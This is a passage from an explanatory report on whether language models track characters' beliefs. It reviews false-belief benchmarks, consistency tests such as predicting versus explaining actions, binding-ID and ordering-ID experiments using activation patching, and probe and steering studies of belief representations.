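| Rivière and colleagues, added questions | Two | One or none | Questions about the mover and the facts | Yes |
| Birch and Bloom's task | Four in the original | One | Containers change position | No, if all four remain |

A model can solve one of Kosinski's tasks without storing "jam" as what Anna believes. If it tracks what is in the container and whether she has been misled, it will answer all 16 of the task's prompts correctly. Guessing is very unlikely to work, because a model had to get all 16 right, out of 640 prompts in total, to solve a single task. Someone guessing between two answers would do that about once in 65,000 attempts. The true-belief stories also catch a model that always answers as if the character is mistaken, and the reversed stories catch one that answers "jam"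 more readily than "ice cream" whatever the story says.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied to Kosinski that researchers should also rule out associative learning, in which a model links certain kinds of story with certain answers. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as psychologists do when they study animals. More true-belief controls would help, but they would not distinguish a model that represents only that Anna is wrong from one that represents what she thinks.

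None of the tests in the table has two characters with different false beliefs, although such a story is easy to write. For example, Tom sees the marble in the drawer and leaves. Sally sees it move to the basket and leaves too, and then Anne puts it in the box. A model that only kept track of who is out of date would mark both Tom and Sally, and could not predict which of them will go to the drawer. If it ruled out the box and guessed between the other two places for each character, it would have a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in ten such stories. The order would have to vary between stories so that the first character to leave does not always match the first place mentioned.

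FANToM, another test in de Haan and colleagues' review, comes closer to this in one way. It uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say, and it asks about the beliefs of several of them. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question of a given type correctly, which makes lucky guesses much less likely to count. On the strictest measure, the best model, o1-preview, scored 44.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o3-mini at high effort. But a character who missed part of a conversation may simply lack a piece of information, and a model can often answer questions about that character by keeping track of who was there.

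## Do a model's belief attributions hold together?

A reader who represents what Sally believes can use that belief to answer several questions. If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, she will say so when a friend asks, and she will go there when she wants to play. The reader can also infer her belief from her actions. If she walks past the basket and opens a drawer, she probably thinks the marble is in the drawer. A model that stores one belief and uses it every time should give compatible answers to all of these questions, whereas a model that has learned a separate shortcut for each kind of question may give answers that each sound plausible but contradict each other.

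Consistent answers are evidence that a model isn't using a set of unrelated shortcuts, but they don't show that it represents a belief. A model that records only that Sally's information is out of date would also give consistent answers in a story with two places, and a model that stores registrations would do so with any number of places.

### Predicting and explaining the same action

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o uses a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions. In their first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes is in each container, and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o has to predict which container Jason would open. Combining nine possible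 sets of contents, nine sets of beliefs and three sets of preferences gives 243 scenarios.

The second task has the same structure, but the character is at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about the genres. Waiting for the later film corresponds to walking to the basket.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several sets of rules. The full set combines beliefs, desires and effort, so it predicts that Jason will cross the room only if he thinks that the basket has fruit he likes and the box doesn't. Each of the other sets omits part of this. The table gives their figures for how often GPT-4o's predictions matched those of each set.

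| Rules based on | Fruit task | Film task |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Cost only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

The 87.2% agreement with the full rules is only slightly higher than the figure for a model that always answered "box", which would agree about 85% of the time. The 36 scenarios in which Jason should cross the room are more informative. If each was scored as either a match or a mismatch, the percentages imply that GPT-4o got 34 right. It could not have done this by tracking only that Jason has a belief, or that his belief is false, because the answer depends on which fruit he thinks is where. But the prompt states his beliefs, so the task shows that GPT-4o could use them without testing whether it could infer them.

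The same calculation also changes how the film task results should be interpreted. GPT-4o seems to have chosen the later film in all 36 scenarios where the character's beliefs favoured it. But it also chose the later film in almost half of the other 207, where the full rules favour the earlier one. Muchovej and colleagues also think the drop probably occurs because the film task involves waiting time instead of effort. GPT-4o did not apply the same principle consistently across the two settings, but its errors were mostly about waiting, so they are weak evidence about whether it represented beliefs.

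The researchers then reversed the problem by telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.39 when it had to infer both and 0.18 when it inferred desires alone. Its predictions of actions had a correlation of 0.48.

The last test was whether GPT-4o's explanations were consistent with its own predictions. If GPT-4o's explanation is that Jason went to the basket because he thinks it has oranges, GPT-4o should also predict that someone with that belief will go to the basket. The table shows how often GPT-4o predicted the original action from the beliefs or desires it had inferred.

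| What GPT-4o inferred | Fruit task | Film task |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The bottom row is the easiest to interpret. It covers 18 prompts per task, with each of nine sets of contents paired with both possible actions. A model that gave the same explanation for both actions would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o scored 10 out of 18 in the fruit task, so its explanations were almost unrelated to its predictions. Its film scores are higher, but it predicted the later film so readily that many different explanations would have led it to either choice.

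A stricter test applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions to calculate how probable each belief or desire should be, given the action. In the fruit task, no correlation between these probabilities and GPT-4o's own inferences was much above 0.1.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not use a single account of Jason's mind for both tasks. It's weaker evidence about what GPT-4o represented, since it handled beliefs most consistently. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly, but they tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They compared it with rules, not people, so the study doesn't show how consistent a person would be.

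### Asking models to list the beliefs

Jason's beliefs were in the prompt, but in most stories the reader has to work out what characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to do this explicitly for 895 short stories from ToMBench. For each story, the model lists the facts, what each character believes about them, and what each character believes about other characters' beliefs. Every entry names a holder and states one thing the holder believes.

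GPT-5 then compares the model's list with a reference list written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose because its lists came closest to people's on 21 other stories. An entry matches only if both the holder and the content of the belief are right. The score for a story is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's entries that match and R is the share of the reference entries that the model's list includes.

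The best of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 61.6%. Every model did better on the facts of the story than on the characters' beliefs about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5% on facts and 52.9% on these beliefs, and Mistral Small scored 86.1% and 42.3%.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. A model can copy facts from the story, but it has to select which beliefs to list. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 14 entries per story, while the reference lists had about 25, so many of its misses may be beliefs it left out. The scores also depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge, the scores of the five models they compared rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking hardly changed.

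The overall score does not separate mistakes about who holds a belief from mistakes about what the belief is, but a second task gives some indication. The model receives the reference list and labels each entry in seven ways, including what kind of thing the belief is about and whether it is private, shared by some characters or known to all. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labeled the kind of thing 86.4% of the time, but who had access to it only 66.9% of the time. No model scored above 75% on access.

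This suggests that models have more trouble with who knows something than with what that person knows, but the comparison is rough. The labels for access follow rules that a model might not guess. For example, a character's unshared belief counts as private even if it is about a public event. The labels for content are also so broad that a model can label a belief as about a location without knowing which location the character has in mind.

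Individual stories show the two kinds of mistake more clearly. In one, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six multiple-choice questions correctly, including one about where Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei will look. But in its list of beliefs, Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei knows about the move. This is a mistake about the holder, because the move happened but Zhang Wei wasn't there to see it. It also contradicts the model's answer that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. Only two of the four options for each question were containers in the story, so the model could have found the right answers by elimination.

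Gemini 2.5 Pro got the content of Bohan's beliefs wrong in a story where he sees his friend Xiuya's enormous dog and says she has an elephant. The model correctly answered that Bohan was joking, but it listed both "Xiuya has a dog" and "Xiuya has an elephant" among his beliefs. Mistral Large made a similar mistake about Linda, who struggled with a printer for an hour and then sarcastically called it easy to use. The model recognised her sarcasm but still listed the printer being easy to use as one of her beliefs.

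Bawatneh and colleagues point out that the models produced the lists and the answers separately, so a list doesn't show how a model reached its answer. When the two conflict, the model has given inconsistent accounts of the story, but either could be closer to what it represented while reading. Models also rank differently on the two tasks. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering the questions.

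### The same belief, held by "I" and by Mary

If a model stores the content of a belief separately from its holder, it should be able to attribute the same content to different people. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this with true and false claims that followed phrases such as "I believe that" or "Mary believes that". The model had to say whether the person held the belief, which the text already stated.

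The researchers later extended the study from 15 models to 24, again with 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the main results. The table shows how much less often the models acknowledged a false belief than a true one. The newer models are GPT-4o (May 2024) and those released after it.

| Who holds the belief | Newer models | Older models |
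|---|---|---|
| "I" | 34.3% less | 38.6% less |
| A third person, such as Mary | 1.6% less | 15.5% less |

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that newer models were right about 95% of false beliefs attributed to a third person but only 62.6% of those attributed to "I".

The gap seems more likely to come from a habit of correcting the user than from an inability to represent false beliefs, because the newer models had little trouble with false beliefs attributed to Mary. In a conversation with a chatbot, "I" refers to the user, and developers train models to give users accurate information. Nature Asia reports that the models tended to correct the false claim instead of acknowledging that the user believed it. Suzgun and colleagues also suggest that a habit of correcting facts may be responsible.

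That explanation still needs a direct test. A user could state a false belief and then ask, "What would I have answered if this had come up in a quiz this morning?" A model that had recorded the user's belief and merely tended to correct it should predict that the user would have given the false answer. If the model predicted the correct answer, it might have lost track of what the user believed, or its tendency to correct the user might be strong enough to affect this question too.

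The good results for Mary also prove little, because a model can pass by checking that the claim in the question matches the claim after "Mary believes that". They show that models can repeat the same words for different holders, which is much easier than keeping a belief separate from its holder and drawing conclusions from it.

### Acting on a prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a language model that can predict what someone will do cannot necessarily adapt to it. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that behaviour functional theory of mind. Psychologists can often test only the first in people, because people normally use their predictions to respond to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between the two abilities a "knowing-doing gap".

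In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, which is how many fewer points per round the model scored than perfect play would. Choosing at random has a regret of about 1.

Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048, but its actual regret was 0.971, hardly better than random. Mixtral, the best language model, had a regret of 0.542. A simple program that learned from earlier rounds had a regret of 0.083.

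The result is striking, but these models are very old, and the opponent has no belief to represent. A model can predict the opponent's next move just from the repetition in its earlier moves.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used a game that does involve beliefs. The model and its teammate, B, are in a room where players move objects between containers. B may leave before someone changes what is in a bag. B must then say what the bag contains and earns a point for a correct answer. Telling B the answer loses half a point and passing loses nothing, so the model should tell B only if B is wrong about the contents.

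Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ran further tests on some of the more capable ones, without letting them reason before responding. These more capable models were right 99.7% of the time when asked what B wrongly thought was in the container, but only 64.3% of the time when they had to decide whether to tell B what was in it. The second test mixed true-belief and false-belief scenarios, and always telling B would have scored 50%. The most common mistake was telling teammates what they already knew.

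This is almost the opposite of what holder-tracking predicts. A model that recorded only whether B's belief was out of date could speak up at the right times but might not be able to identify what B believed. These models could identify B's belief but often did not act on whether it was true. However, the 99.7% result is not firm evidence that they represented the belief's content, because in Ackerman's examples B sees one object go into the container and another replaces it later. A model could therefore answer correctly by naming whichever object isn't there now.

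Models that could reason before acting did much better, and the best were close to perfect. When they had to act without reasoning, the newest models also matched people at judging what others knew. The gap between what models say and what they do is therefore no longer a general feature of language models, at least in this game.

### People are inconsistent too

People do not always give compatible answers either. Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" made people more likely to say that a character was mistaken, although it added no information about the character. Many of the children who heard about the ball that was also a rattle said that Susi would look in the wrong box, even though she had all the information she needed. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot represent beliefs, since they may know how to answer but lose track of a detail, misunderstand a question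 or respond too quickly.

A model's contradictions could have similar causes. If so, they should become more common when the model has more to keep track of, and less common when it has help. Both happened in Ackerman's game. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate when the players' knowledge changed more often, while adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy at deciding whether to tell B rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. In OmniToM, detailed instructions and two worked examples also raised Llama 3.3 70B's score for listing beliefs from 45.5% to 67.5% on the 21 stories with lists written by people.

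But this kind of help can also do the difficult part for the model. Ackerman's list states what B believes, so the model no longer has to work it out from who was in the room. The list does show that the models understood the rules, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain their earlier mistakes. A model that reasons before choosing a move can write "B still thinks the apple is in the bag" and refer back to that sentence when it chooses. The sentence records what B believes, but it doesn't show whether the belief was in the model's activations before the model wrote it.

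Newer models are more consistent, though people still do better. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of part of FANToM, the conversation test with all-or-nothing scoring. GPT-5.5 got full credit on 67.4% of the question sets, compared with 87.5% for people and 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. The rerun used a different grading method, so the comparison with the older scores is approximate. The newer models were better at choosing between stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well on both.

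Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there to hear about it. The model answered that he thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good as the official one, because it takes account of who Collin thinks he is talking to.

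Even a clear contradiction has more than one explanation. A model might never have stored what B thinks, or it might have stored it and failed to use it when choosing a move. Both would produce the same wrong move, so researchers have to look for the belief in the model's activations to tell which happened.

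## How language models tie names to attributes

To record that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, a model has to connect "Sally" with "basket" and keep that pair separate from whatever it has stored about Anne. The same problem arises in text that doesn't involve beliefs. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Lima. The model has to store which name goes with which city, because the words "Alice", "Paris", "Bob" and "Lima" alone would be the same if the two people swapped cities.

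Psychologists call this the binding problem and know it best from vision, where a viewer has to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out that a language model must solve it in its activations. Facts from training, such as that Paris is in France, are in the model's parameters. But Alice is made up, so the model has no information about where she lives until it reads the text.

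### Copying activations from one text to another

Feng and Steinhardt used activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of a model's activations from one text into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Lima." and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second text, "Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo.", and save those too.
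3. In the activations from the first text, replace the ones at "Paris" with the ones at "Oslo", and leave the rest as they were.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives and where Bob lives.

If the model still answers "Paris" for Alice after patching, it doesn't rely on the activations at that word. If it answers "Oslo" for Alice and "Lima" for Bob, the copied activations contain both the city and whatever ties it to Alice. Patching can show that the model uses information, while a probe can show only that the information is present in the activations.

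Feng and Steinhardt's texts named each person's country, and the model, a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, had to give its capital. When they replaced the activations at the first person's country with those from another text, the model gave the new country's capital for that person and still answered correctly for the other person. In the example, the model would now answer that Alice lives in Oslo, although Oslo was Carol's city in the original text. If the activations at "Oslo" had tied the city to Carol by name, the model would have had no city for Alice, so the activations must contain something that matches whichever person comes first.

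This could simply be the word's position in the text. To check, Feng and Steinhardt altered the signals that tell the model where each token is, so that the two names in effect traded places, and did the same with the two countries. The answers changed very little. (They write that the model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text, but they explain that this is only shorthand.)

### Binding IDs

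Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model gives each pair an internal marker, which they call a binding ID. If the pairs are numbered k = 0, 1 and so on, the activations are roughly

activation of name *e* in pair *k* = f(*e*) + b(*k*)

activation of attribute *a* in pair *k* = g(*a*) + c(*k*)

Here f(*e*) is a vector for the name itself, such as "Alice", and b(*k*) is the marker for names in pair *k*. g(*a*) is a vector for the attribute, such as "Paris", and c(*k*) is the marker for attributes in that pair. The two markers in a pair are different vectors, but the model matches them. To answer where Alice lives, it finds the city whose marker matches hers.

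If the activations are sums like these, we should be able to swap the markers without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated c(1) − c(0) by subtracting the first attribute's activation from the second's and averaging over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular countries. They added this difference to the first attribute's activation and subtracted it from the second's. In the example, "Paris" now has the second marker and "Lima" has the first, so the model should answer that Alice lives in Lima. The table shows how often the answers still matched the original text.

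| Markers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the attributes | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

A score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's answer. If the swap had only damaged the activations, the model would have been right about half the time by chance. Swapping both sets of markers made them match again and restored the original answers. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

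The markers also seem to be fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from a different task, about coloured shapes. The model then got 71% of the answers right, compared with 88% with markers from the original task and 33% from guessing. Markers from a task with longer attributes, taken from biographies, worked less well, at 47%. They also found that the model used a different method for one kind of question.

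This is good evidence that models can store an attribute separately from the individual who has it, which is close to the second of the four signs of content. A model that stored "Alice-Paris" as a single unit would not have given these answers. But none of the texts involved beliefs. A binding ID records only that two things go together. Alice and Paris could go together because she lives there, hates it, or wrongly thinks she is there.

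### Markers for order of mention

The formula does not specify what information the markers contain. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that the markers mainly encode the order in which things appear, which they call an ordering ID. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lists of seven objects in seven lettered boxes. In one list, the coffee was in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. The model then had to complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contained.

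The researchers collected the model's activations at the box's letter in that last sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one of these directions in the order the boxes were mentioned, whatever their letters were.

They then pushed the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two, the map. But the third step gave "map" again, and the fourth skipped the coat and gave "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a stretch of the direction, so two steps can land in the same stretch and one step can jump over another. On average, the push favoured each object most when the number of steps matched that object's place in the list.

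The researchers put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which moved every token but kept the boxes in the same order. Values along the direction were closely related to a box's order in the list and almost unrelated to its position in the text.

Another control is more important for tests of false belief. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists to keep the objects and boxes in the same order without placing any object in a box. The ordering IDs of the objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. Matching ordering IDs therefore don't show that the model has recorded a relation between two things. In many false-belief stories, Sally is the first character and the basket is the first container, so a model could link them just because both came first.

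The three language models tested in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) seem to count facts instead of names. Zhou used texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone in Carol's position, the activations at the end of the question resembled those for a second fact more than those for a third in at least 96% of cases in each model.

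Zhou also copied the whole activation at the end of a question about one list of four facts into a question about another list with different names and foods. If the activation encodes a fact's position, copying it from a question about the third fact should make the model give the third food in the new list. Qwen gave the food in the matching position in 81% of cases, Gemma in 72% and Llama in 51%, and the models rarely gave the complete answer from the original list. At this stage, the activation specified which fact to retrieve but contained little of the fact itself.

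People in real texts usually have more than one attribute. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts about where several people were born and where they live now. They found that the model numbers both the person and the relation. If Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation, the model marks his city, Berlin, as belonging to person 2 and relation 2. Changing the relation number made the model favour a different fact about the same person. A model might use a similar scheme to keep Sally's belief about the marble apart from her belief about the key, but the experiments did not test this.

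### When order is not enough

Using order to find an answer works well in short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that it becomes unreliable in longer ones. They designed pairs of texts in which different ways of finding an answer would give different results. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second text into the first. The table shows what the model should then answer, depending on how it finds the answer.

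| How the model finds the answer | What the copied activation contains | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| By order | The second pair | Jam |
| By name | Ann | Ale |
| By a direct pointer to the answer | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The researchers ran this test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of 20 groups of items. Order alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, as though the model had only an approximate position for it. The name and the direct pointer helped the model choose among these nearby groups.

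The model needs something like the direct pointer because the activations at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" cannot depend on the later word "tea". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name with tea attached to it, but it can follow a pointer to "Tim" stored at the word "tea". The pointer was most important when the answer came first in its group, and the name was most important when the answer came last.

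To check that the activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" after they copied the activation, which makes sense if the activation held a pointer that now had no target. When they copied the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

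Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined all three methods in a formula that predicts how a small Gemma model divides its probability among the possible answers. The formula scored about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact order scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. Much of that failure came from treating order as exact, because order alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84 when the researchers let it be imprecise.

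False-belief stories usually have only two or three characters, and tying names to attributes by order works best with so few. Finding that a model uses order in such a story is therefore weak evidence about how it tracks the beliefs of a dozen characters in a novel.

Models can also store a connection that they do not use for some tasks. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of several characters, one after another. A probe on the activations in one character's description could also read the previous character's trait, which the model stored in a separate form. The model used this second copy to work out who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall, for which it used the original description. Likewise, finding Sally's belief with a probe would not show that the model uses it to predict where she will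 look.

The same study tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which "food" must be tied to both Alice and Bob. Open-weight models were close to chance on questions about these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly. Newer models may therefore bind names to attributes in ways that the experiments on older models did not find.

### Following objects through a story

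Nothing moves in most of these texts, but a false-belief story includes a marble that is moved. Earlier studies, which used puzzles about numbered boxes, found that only large models trained on a lot of computer code could follow objects through a series of moves. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories. In one, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag while tidying her room and then moves it to a drawer. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations, only one of which had the character pick up the object from where it really was.

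People who chose between the two continuations were right 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89% with one object in one place to 76% with three objects. Accuracy in the Pythia models rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right, even with four objects in four places.

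A model might do well because it has learned that keys are often in drawers. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, such as "rint" and "pothlard", or with things that can't be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories much lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. This is strong evidence that the models were not relying on what they had learned about the objects.

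In one of the simplest stories, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer the story never mentioned. A model could choose correctly by favouring places that have already appeared. The invented words would not reveal this shortcut because they replace only the objects, not the places. The results from stories with several moves are more convincing because the wrong place has often appeared too.

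A model can also follow an object without following a belief about it. The largest Pythia model was right about nearly 90% of these stories, but in the study by Rivière and colleagues, the Pythia models never did better than guessing on false-belief passages. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in other ways.

### Binding markers and object files

Binding markers resemble the object files that people seem to use for tracking things they see. The comparison is this report's own, but some of the researchers make related ones. Feng and Steinhardt cite Anne Treisman, who helped develop the idea of object files, on the binding problem in people. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, mention the theory that people keep a mental file for each thing in a conversation. Zhou compares ordering in models with human memory for lists.

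Language models resemble people tracking objects most clearly in that both separate an individual from its features. People can follow a cross on a screen without remembering anything that distinguishes it from the others, and a model can mark something as belonging to the second pair whatever that pair contains. The activations that Zhou copied between lists are a particularly close parallel to Pylyshyn's visual indexes, because they picked out a fact without describing it. People also confuse objects that come close together on the screen, much as models confuse items that are close together in a list.

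An object file finds an individual again by following it through space and time, while an ordering ID relies on when the text mentioned it. But this difference may have more to do with the input than with the system. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that a model that takes both pictures and text marks objects in a picture by their location. When they swapped the markers of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour at least 93% of the time.

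Their limits also differ. People can follow about four or five moving objects. To find a comparable limit for models, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave them lists of pairs and measured how long a list had to be before recall fell halfway to chance. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, this length grew by about three-quarters with each doubling of model size (roughly in proportion to N^0.82, where N is the number of parameters). One model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 38 pairs. Size was not the only factor. In a separate test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters stayed between three and six pairs.

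These numbers don't show that a small language model has a better memory than a person. Halfway to chance is a lenient standard, and a model can go back to the activations of any earlier word, while a person can't see where a cross was once it has moved.

A visual index stays attached to an object as it moves, and the person can update the file. An ordering ID belongs to a fact in the text, and Zhou found that it stays almost the same as the model reads further facts. This is the most important difference for false-belief tests, because when Anne moves the marble, the model must use the new fact to say where the marble is and still find the old one to say where Sally will look.

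## Reading a character's belief out of a model's activations

The simplest way to check whether a model still has the marble's old place stored as Sally's belief is to train a probe on its activations. Researchers run the model on many texts, save its activations x at a chosen layer and token, and label each text 1 or 0 according to what they hope to read out. The probe then calculates

probability that the label is 1 = σ(w · x + b)

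Here w contains one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new texts. The weights also define a direction. The further the activations lie along w, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the label 1.

A high score on new texts shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call such evidence "merely correlational" and recommend following it up by changing the activations. For example, when researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models got worse at choosing the matching verb.

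A probe can rely on parts of the activations that hardly affect what the model does next. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports this for ordinary probes trained on 50 concepts. Probes restricted to directions with more influence on later layers detected the concepts almost as well and were much better for steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction to change the output.

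A probe's accuracy also depends on what the label measures. A probe trained to predict "what Noor believes" will use any signal in the activations that correlates with the label, and that signal may be much simpler than a belief.

### Noor and the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes to read a character's beliefs from the activations of two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Both have about 7 billion parameters and are small and old by 2026 standards. The stories came from BigToM, a test by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

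The researchers added a sentence to the end of each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and saved each attention head's activations at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the added sentence was true from Noor's point of view, and another to predict whether it was true from the point of view of an all-knowing reader, which they call the oracle.

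Probes on many attention heads accurately predicted the oracle's label. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at the character's label, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. A single probe predicting both labels at once also did fairly well on some of the middle-layer heads.

These labels apply to a sentence that the researchers supplied, so the probe only has to indicate whether a sentence about oat milk fits Noor's view, not produce the words "oat milk" itself. The table shows all four combinations for this story, with an extra column for whether Noor is out of date.

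| What Noor saw | Added sentence says | True in fact | Noor is out of date | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | Almond milk | Yes | No | Yes |
| The swap | Oat milk | No | No | No |
| Not the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not the swap | Oat milk | No | Yes | Yes |

A model could work out the last column from the two before it, without storing what Noor believes. It would keep the sentence's actual truth value if Noor is up to date and reverse it if she is not. For example, if she misses the swap, a sentence saying the pitcher contains oat milk is false, so the model would reverse "false" to "true", which is the correct label. The same rule works for every story with two possible states.

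A probe this simple cannot do the reversing, so the model would have to do it. If a head carried the two middle columns only as separate signals, no setting of w and b would get more than three of the four rows right, or 75%. The scores above 80% therefore suggest that these heads carry something closer to a final answer about Noor. The model could have reached that answer either by reversal or by comparing the sentence with a stored belief.

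A test with a third kind of milk would distinguish these explanations. Suppose Noor fills the pitcher with soy milk, then replaces it with oat milk, and the coworker swaps that for almond milk while she is away. A model that only reverses verdicts would accept sentences about both soy milk and oat milk, because both are false and Noor is out of date. If the model had stored her belief, it would accept only the sentence about oat milk. Zhu and colleagues' labels did not require this distinction.

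### Pushing the model towards Noor's view

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models used this information. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed those heads' activations along various directions while the model answered two-option questions about what characters believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for true beliefs and for false beliefs, and the percentage of scenarios in which the model got both right.

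| Direction of the push | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

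The direction that best predicted the character's view had almost no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have overpowered it. Another possibility is that Mistral did not use that direction to answer, even though a probe could read it.

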